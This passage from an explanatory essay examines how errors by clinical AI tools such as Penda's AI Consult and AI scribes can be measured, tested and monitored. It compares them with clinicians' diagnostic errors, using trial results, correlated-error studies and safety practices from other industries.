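Penda collected feedback with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Clinicians rated 12.5% of the 155,450 responses they received. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the prompt, and between 4% and 7% in later weeks. This suggests that the revisions made the tool more useful, but clinicians may approve of a response that is wrong, and they can't rate an alert that never appeared. Retraining an AI scribe on doctors' edits would have a similar flaw, because the edits correct only the errors that doctors noticed and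 the scribe would learn little about the omissions they missed.

### From a corrected error to a permanent test

Software engineers add a test for each fault they fix and rerun it before every later release. These regression tests check whether old faults have returned or new ones have appeared.

Suppose the hospital in the dizziness case tells its scribe always to record how a symptom began. It can save a re-enacted version of the consultation as a test, which the scribe passes only if its note mentions the sudden onset. An LLM's output varies, so the hospital should run the test many times and set a minimum pass rate. It should also vary the patient's wording, with phrases such as "it hit me all at once", so that the scribe doesn't pass just by recognising one phrase.

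The new instruction could easily cause another error. If a patient never says how the dizziness began, a model that must always record the onset may invent one, replacing an omission with a hallucination. The same instructions affect every note an LLM writes, so engineers can't repair one part and assume that the rest will stay the same. The hospital therefore needs to keep its tests from earlier faults and add one in which the correct note records the onset as unknown.

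Suppose the hospital has 200 such tests, and the new version passes 12 that the old one failed but fails 5 that the old one passed. The new version passes seven more tests overall, but the hospital should still reject it if one of the five new failures is a missing drug allergy.

Some faults appear only in real use. When many Penda clinicians used AI Consult at once, it became so slow that its advice arrived too late. Penda hadn't seen this in testing and found it by watching clinicians at work. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

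If a new version causes trouble, the hospital can return to the previous one (rollback). It needs to have saved the old model, prompt, settings and connected software together, since restoring only the prompt may not restore the old behaviour. The hospital should also try the new version in a few clinics first and decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as two confirmed omissions of an allergy in a week.

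A hospital may be unable to roll back an update because the vendor has withdrawn the old model. Rolling back also restores the fault that the update was meant to fix. Notes that the faulty new version wrote remain in patients' records, and the hospital can find and correct them only if it recorded which version wrote each note.

Regression tests and rollback are standard practice in software engineering, and there is little reason to think they would work worse in a hospital. But we lack evidence of how many clinical errors they prevent, and Penda's study measured the effect of the whole tool rather than of any one fix.

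### Second opinions

Patients with serious injuries often have several, and doctors can overlook one while treating another. Abimanyi-Ochom and colleagues describe a study of 3,265 injured children at an American hospital with a dedicated trauma team. A trauma surgeon re-examined each child within 24 hours and daily after that, and fewer diagnoses were delayed. The study had no randomised control group.

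Software can also give the second opinion. In a trial with 1,620 readings of heart tracings, trainees were generally more accurate when they could see the computer's interpretation. But software can only help if doctors use the information it provides. In another trial, 190 emergency patients completed a computerised psychiatric interview, which often identified a mental disorder. Doctors rarely diagnosed or treated the disorder, even when they received the result.

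Patients now get second opinions from AI themselves. A First Opinion piece in STAT, co-written by Raj Manrai of Harvard DBMI, describes a boy with chronic pain whose mother had seen 17 physicians without a diagnosis. She entered his scan reports and history into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord. A single success doesn't show how often such advice is right, or how many families get unnecessary tests because of it.

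The equivalent for an AI tool is a second model that checks its output. The evidence so far comes from written cases and test notes. Models from different companies corrected each other better than models from the same company did, and ratings from three models helped doctors resist planted errors. However, AI checkers were poor at detecting omissions.

### Triggers and live monitoring

The electronic triggers that researchers use to count errors can also prevent harm if somebody acts on them in time. In a trial that randomised 72 American primary care clinicians, software searched for findings that suggested cancer but had not been followed up. Telling the clinicians about these findings led to faster evaluation and more patients receiving follow-up. This is some of the best evidence for any of these measures because it comes from a randomised trial with real patients, although the trial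 didn't show that patients lived longer.

How well a warning works depends largely on how it reaches the clinician. A study of 1,163 abnormal laboratory results found that automatic notifications didn't guarantee timely follow-up. A trial with 733 cases used emails, then up to three phone calls, then a message to the clinical director. This helped, but some cases were still missed, and the researchers recommended adding a case coordinator as a backup.

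For AI, the counterpart is live monitoring. Penda tracks how many visits end with a serious AI Consult alert unresolved, which it calls the "left in red" rate. It also built a "shadow mode", in which the tool checks a visit and records its alerts without showing them to the clinician. In the first month of its study, Penda found that clinicians with alerts turned on left only slightly fewer of them unresolved than clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Penda could then work out whether the alerts were wrong, invisible or ignored. This monitoring can't find errors the AI missed, so a hospital would still need to review a random sample of visits.

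### The AI Consult study

The first version of AI Consult, which Agweyu and colleagues audited, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. In the second version, GPT-4o automatically checks each section of the record, such as the diagnosis, when the clinician finishes it, but the clinician makes every decision. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious problem before continuing.

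Korom and colleagues studied this version at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic, which left 57 with it and 49 without it. The paper reports 39,849 visits, though the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

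During February, which Penda treated as an induction period, clinicians got used to the tool and Penda fixed its faults. In March, it began what it calls active deployment. Colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians in using the tool, and Penda showed them how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The table shows how much lower the error rates were with the tool than without it, with 95% confidence intervals:

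| Type of error | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, or about 5.5 per 100. Since this was a 16% reduction, the rate must have fallen from about 34.5% of visits to 29%. By the same calculation, treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49%. The raters therefore still found many errors with the tool in use.

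The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others, so clinicians evidently paid more attention to alerts after active deployment began. But we can't credit the coaching with the whole improvement. Penda also fixed technical problems before the main period, because early in the induction period the tool was slow and didn't always display its alerts. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, and the effect on testing errors was slightly smaller in the main period.

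Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The raters agreed only weakly on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error (kappa = 0.232). They judged visits from the records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Visits also took longer with the tool (median 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it).

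Patients in the AI group didn't clearly do better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. What patients do after a visit can also be a misleading measure of their care. They were less likely to seek care elsewhere if their clinician had prescribed an inappropriate drug (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drug.

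### The randomised trial that followed

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began at Penda four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers the trial, which included 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians at 16 clinics. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as symptoms that hadn't gone away.

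Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which means no effect. The adjustment mattered because the clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant, which could mislead a reader who doesn't know that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

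Treatment failure was so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers. The results still make a large benefit unlikely, because they are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The tool did improve the documented quality of care. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group. They found no clear difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics. The trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool. In the 1,000 visits with red alerts that the panel reviewed, clinicians followed the tool's advice fully in only 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

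### Counting the net effect

The panel judged 4.2% of those 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A hospital that looked only at this figure might reject the tool, even though diagnoses were better with it. The net effect matters for patients, which is the number of errors a tool prevents minus the number it causes.

In the first study, diagnostic errors fell from about 345 to 290 per 1,000 visits, a net reduction of 55. The net reduction would be the same whether the tool prevented 55 errors and caused none or prevented 75 and caused 20. A more cautious tool that caused only 5 errors but prevented only 20 would leave patients with 40 more diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits than one that caused 20 and prevented 75.

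The count should weigh errors by severity, because preventing 55 missed colds wouldn't make up for causing five missed strokes. It should also include the tool's drawbacks, such as longer visits. The extra three minutes per visit in the first study might have reduced errors even without AI. But in visits of the same length, clinicians in the AI group still made fewer treatment errors, according to an LLM's ratings. In the later trial, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

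Engineers should still try to reduce the errors that the tool causes when its net effect is good. If it causes 20 errors per 1,000 patients and engineers can eliminate half of them without losing any of its benefits, another 10 patients per 1,000 will avoid an error. The hospital also has to measure the net effect again when the model, the prompt or the clinicians change. It needs a comparison group for this, and can run the tool in shadow mode to see what it would have told the clinicians in that group.

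### Could AI find errors before they happen?

Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at Harvard Medical School, thinks AI could change how medicine deals with diagnostic error. NIHR PSRC Network's *The AI Human intersection* (2026), the notice for a webinar he was due to give in April, summarises his argument. Research on diagnosis has mostly judged errors after the event, in the hope that patterns would show hospitals what to change. Generative AI offers a different approach, "identifying errors before they happen". The technologies he mentions include scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise more work than they could check themselves.

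NPR describes a case of the kind he has in mind. A clinician in Nairobi thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the boy home, a reviewer could have found the error only after someone else had diagnosed the defect.

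In the first study, AI Consult ran in shadow mode for the group without the tool, so clinicians couldn't see its alerts. Staff filed five patient safety reports about this group. In three of these cases, AI Consult had produced red alerts that might have prevented the error if the clinician had seen them. One of these three patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died.

However, alerts need to be accurate, and these often didn't match the raters' judgements. They found a diagnostic error in only 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, and in 20.5% of those that ended with a green tick. For decisions about tests, the colour didn't predict errors. The raters' disagreements with each other make these figures uncertain, but the error rate after a green tick is far too high for a hospital to treat the tick as proof that the diagnosis is right.

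The clinician also has to see the alert and act on it. An infant in the AI group died after the tool had repeatedly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the induction period, and Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

The record also has to contain the relevant facts. In three of the study's 12 safety reports, AI Consult couldn't have helped because the clinician hadn't entered the necessary details or the patient had left early. It would also have lacked necessary information in the dizziness case, where the note didn't mention the sudden onset. The Armstrong Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Medicine* (2025), a post from Johns Hopkins, also describes patients' records as too flawed to train diagnostic AI. It recommends checking diagnoses through long-term follow-up across several health systems, and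 monitoring AI for hidden errors after hospitals start using it.

That follow-up is a form of retrospective review, so Rodman's approach can't entirely replace the older one. Hospitals will need to look back at what happened to patients to find out whether the alerts were right. They will also need investigations to find causes that no alert can correct, such as a rota that leaves nobody on duty who can read a CT scan.

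Live checking could still give reviewers better cases to study. When a clinician changes a diagnosis after an alert and the new one proves correct, the software has recorded a near miss that nobody would otherwise have reported. A hospital could collect these cases and look for the steps at which its clinicians most often need correcting, without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

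## Where does the comparison between AI and clinicians fail?

Medicine developed its methods for studying error with clinicians in mind. Doctors in different hospitals mostly make their mistakes separately, but an AI tool that hundreds of hospitals share can make the same mistake in all of them. A doctor who was careful last month will probably be careful this month, but a vendor can change an AI tool overnight, so its past performance is a less reliable guide. AI also gets different cases wrong than clinicians do, and it has no professional duty to the patient.

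### Many hospitals, one mistake

A doctor with a wrong idea about dizziness puts only their own patients at risk, while the same error in an AI model affects patients at every hospital that uses it. Switching vendors may not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 written radiology questions to 34 different models that an organisation can run on its own computers. The models came from seven families, including Llama and Qwen. On the worst question, about a diagnosis in a child, all 34 were wrong, and 33 chose an answer that could plausibly have led to serious harm. The 15 worst questions accounted for about 46% of all such high-risk errors (374 of roughly 816). No radiologists answered the same questions, so some may have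 been hard for anyone.

The researchers also combined models into panels of three. On average, all three members gave the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions. The average error rate of the 34 models was 26.5%. If three models with that rate made errors independently, they would all be wrong on only 1.9% of the questions (0.265³), and they would choose the same wrong answer even less often.

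*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are each more accurate. A hospital that buys the two most accurate products may therefore get two that make many of the same errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The models' errors were so similar that their nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The equivalent figure for people on the same questions was 5.79. This comparison is biased in people's favor because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so most of those people could never be wrong at once.

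### What 5,000 reviewed notes are worth

Shared errors also reduce how much reviewers learn from a sample. Suppose they check 5,000 AI-written notes, 100 from each of 50 clinics. Notes from one clinic share a template, a microphone and a set of instructions, so if one note has an error, the others are more likely to have one too. The effective sample size is the number of independent notes that would give the same amount of information:

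effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of notes, m is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between notes in the same group. If ρ is 0.2, the calculation is:

5,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 5,000 / 20.8 ≈ 240

The reviewers would have 5,000 separate observations if ρ were 0, but only 50 if ρ were 1, because the notes from each clinic would then be either all right or all wrong.

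At an error rate of 3%, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point with 5,000 independent notes, but about 2.2 points with the equivalent of 240. If the reviewers found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate, by the rule of three, would be about 1.25% instead of 0.06%.

A correlation of 0.2 is high compared with those in medical trials, where researchers make the same correction for correlation between patients of the same practice. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median correlation of 0.01 in 17 primary care studies, and cites a review with a median of 0.045 and a maximum of 0.28. With a correlation of 0.045, the 5,000 notes would provide as much information as about 917 independent notes.

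But those figures describe patients' outcomes, and software errors could cluster more. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable clustering in one model's errors when the model drew each answer independently. Clustering appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. A hospital would have to estimate the correlation between errors from its own reviews.

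Reviewers can reduce the problem by checking more clinics and fewer notes at each. Ten notes from each of 100 clinics provide about as much information as 357 independent notes (1,000 / 2.8), which is more than the 5,000 notes provided.

The formula also holds for doctors' charts, since one doctor's charts resemble each other. But if all 50 clinics use the same version of an AI scribe, even a precise error rate applies only to that version.

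### An error rate that goes out of date

Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that the name "GPT-4" covered several versions that behaved differently. On a test of identifying prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Updates can also affect the AI models that check other models' work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied five version changes in models that mark essays. Agreement scores clearly shifted after four of them, improving twice and worsening twice. If a hospital uses an LLM to review its scribe's notes, an update to the reviewer could change the measured error rate even if the scribe stays the same.

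An update can also change the type of error an AI makes. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that a newer model wrote longer and more accurate notes, but its longest notes tended to contain more wrong or unsupported statements. Doctors who had learned to look for omissions would need to look for these errors too.

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four. Some changes brought the answers closer to guidelines and others took them further away, though some of the changes may have been due to chance.

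Other upgrades have made little difference. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) compared newer versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT with older ones on China's medical licensing exam and reported stable results. Individual answers can still change between versions when the total score is stable.

Staying with an old version of a model also carries risk, because medicine changes. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical rules. Of the 153 wrong answers that the researchers could classify, 66% gave a rule that Australia had replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% were fabricated. All ten models did better when they could search the web.

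Clinicians also change. They get tired during a shift, and the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have lost some skill within months, but a hospital's doctors don't all change at once.

Frequent updates can make it impossible to measure how often a model makes rare errors. To rule out a severe error rate above 0.1%, reviewers need 3,000 notes without a severe error. At 690 notes a month, that takes more than four months, so they can't finish if the vendor updates the model every three months. They may not know that they have to start again, because, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers can change a model without changing the address other software uses to reach it. A hospital should therefore record the model version and date with every error rate, and require vendors to announce updates in advance.

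### Which cases each gets wrong

A doctor and an AI model can have the same error rate but fail on different patients. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models, all now old, on 2,133 written cases. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five in 34% of cases, and individual physicians did so in 49%. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases (0.34 × 0.49). The study's figures imply about 24%, so some cases were hard for both.

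When the best model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician listed it about 30% of the time. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. Combining one physician's list of diagnoses with a model's list improved accuracy, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. A physician's second opinion can therefore be more useful than the physician's own accuracy suggests.

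Newer models also share some failures with doctors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a chatbot for patients, along with four general models and eight physicians. In eight of 150 simulated consultations, all five AI systems got the main diagnosis wrong. In seven of those eight, every physician who saw the case also got it wrong. The cases may have been very hard, or the answer key may have been doubtful.

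The physicians chose the right main diagnosis in 63.9% of the simplest cases and 36.7% of the most complex, while the accuracy of the AI, Doctorina, hardly changed (83.5% and 80.0%). If this pattern is real, doctors can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to decide which AI answers to check. But the most complex group had only 15 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Most of the researchers also work for Doctorina's developer.

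AI makes some errors that no person would make. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic that replaced pantoprazole, a stomach drug, with "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". A doctor will probably notice such an error.

### The same case, a different answer

When Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina twice on the same cases, its overall accuracy barely changed (82.0% and 80.7%). But of the 143 cases with a usable diagnosis from both runs, it diagnosed 17 (12%) correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other. *AI in respiratory care* found that six chatbots' daily scores were stable for a week, but stable scores don't show whether each chatbot got the same questions wrong every day.

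Running a model several times can expose an unstable answer, but many dangerous errors recur across runs. Wind and colleagues scored how consistently models repeated their answers, with 100 meaning the same answer every time. Models averaged 94.9 when they were right and 87.8 when they made a high-risk error. In a smaller experiment, taking the most common answer from repeated runs changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

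A model's answer can also depend on what the clinician has already written. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent opinion should therefore withhold the clinician's diagnosis from the model.

### Measuring the overlap

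Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how far their clinicians' errors overlap with an AI tool's before they start using it. Clinicians diagnose each case without help, a fixed version of the model diagnoses the same case, and evaluators check both against a reference answer. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
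| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). Both are actually wrong about twice that often, so the model would catch fewer of the clinicians' errors than its accuracy suggests.

The audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if it and the clinicians err on the same cases more than 1.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the uncertainty range includes that limit. At the example's error rates, even a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They also want a new audit after every material version change. Few hospitals could do this alone. Hospitals that use the same version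 could combine their cases, but the result might not apply to a hospital with unusual patients.

### Blame, duty and regret

A doctor who misses a stroke may ask every dizzy patient for years afterwards exactly how the dizziness began, but the software that contributed to the error does not improve as a result unless somebody changes it.

Regret over a missed diagnosis doesn't always improve a doctor's later decisions. Amoei and colleagues cite research in which clinicians gave too much weight to diagnoses they had recently encountered, so a doctor who has just missed a stroke may order too many scans. But doctors' duty to their patients gives them a reason to check their work even when nobody is watching, and software has no such reason.

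Official guidance makes clinicians responsible for checking what AI scribes write. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents, 13 of them specifically about AI scribes. The documents repeatedly treat a scribe's text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed it, but they don't define the support clinicians would need to find omissions or invented facts. Atiku recommends defining a reasonable standard of checking and setting aside time for it.

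Just culture also can't be used to judge a model, because its categories of honest error, risky habit and recklessness depend on what a person knew and intended. A hospital can apply them to the people who chose the tool, released the update or ignored earlier reports. These people may work for the vendor, which the hospital can influence little except through contracts and liability. On the other hand, a model's logs can record mistakes that a doctor would be afraid to report because of the risk to their career.

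### Drugs, devices, laboratories and airlines

Drug safety monitoring may suit clinical AI better than diagnostic error science in some respects, because it is designed for a product that many hospitals share. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* explains that reviewers collect reports from doctors, patients and companies, remove duplicates and look for patterns across cases. ECRI's reporting network already does something similar for AI errors. But a drug normally keeps the same ingredients under the same name, while an AI model may have changed by the time enough reports arrive. Many omissions would also go unreported.

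Device regulation deals with change more directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Integrated Analysis of Non-Blood Biological Fluids* lists change control and continuous monitoring among what European regulators should assess, and says that American rules also cover a product's whole life. Regulation also gives the manufacturer legal duties, which a model can't have. But many AI scribes and chatbots fall outside it, and approving a device as accurate doesn't show whether it errs on the same patients as a hospital's doctors do.

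Laboratory quality control is the best model for noticing a sudden change. *Predicting 72-Hour Fatality in Severe Hyperphosphatemia* describes a Japanese hospital laboratory that measures the same sample several times in a day and again on later days, and takes part in national and regional testing programmes. A hospital could similarly give its AI scribe the same recorded consultations every morning and compare the notes. An outside programme could send one set of recordings to many hospitals. It would need an independent answer key, because comparing each hospital with the average would make a shared error look correct. A fixed set of recordings also can't reveal problems that nobody thought to include.

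In flight-data monitoring, airlines analyse recordings of ordinary flights to find problems such as approaches that were too fast, usually without punishing the pilots. A hospital could similarly study routine records of what the AI produced and what the clinician did with it. This would help with errors that arise from how people and software interact, as in a 2013 crash in San Francisco, when pilots relied on an automatic system to control their speed without realising that they had set it up wrongly.

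A hospital can't define every important omission in advance, the way an airline can define "too fast". In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of doctors and Lufthansa safety staff, describe a related difference. Automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots aren't allowed to use them beyond those limits. It's not yet known whether generative AI can work within similarly clear limits.

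| Model | Shared errors | Version change | Different error patterns | Duty and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety monitoring | Yes | No, reports arrive too slowly | Partly, if somebody notices them | Partly, through the manufacturer |
| Device regulation | Partly, through recalls | Yes, for the tools it covers | No | Partly, through the manufacturer |
| Laboratory quality control | Partly, with outside samples | Yes | Partly, by showing variation | No |
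| Flight-data monitoring | Partly, if hospitals pool data | Partly, if the change is measurable | Yes, for errors between people and software | Partly, by learning without blame |

A hospital could combine these approaches, with daily test recordings to catch changes and pooled reports to find faults that the recordings miss.

### Errors as properties of systems

Someone who studies diagnostic error could reply that much of this comparison wrongly focuses on the individual doctor. Researchers who take the sociotechnical view already study the whole workplace. A July 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine describes patient safety as something that "emerges from the dynamic interplay among multiple actors, incentives, and contexts". On this view, a model's inability to feel regret matters little, because it is the hospital that has to learn.

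Wind and colleagues' results give this reply some support. The researchers tested each model under six conditions, which differed in the information given with the question. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family accounted for 8%. When models received a short explanation written by a clinician, the high-risk error rate fell from 12.0% to 2.6%.

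But the clinicians already knew the right answer when they wrote those explanations. Two of the six conditions used the explanations, so the results make the information look more important than it would be in practice. When the models instead received text retrieved from a radiology website, the high-risk error rate fell only to 9.6%.

The reply is most convincing about blame and about errors that arise between doctors and software, which sociotechnical investigators already study. It is less convincing about shared errors and version changes, because investigations usually treat the hospital as the whole system. In the dizziness case, investigators would have to look outside the hospital to learn that the vendor had updated the scribe that week, or that other hospitals' notes had started leaving out the same detail.
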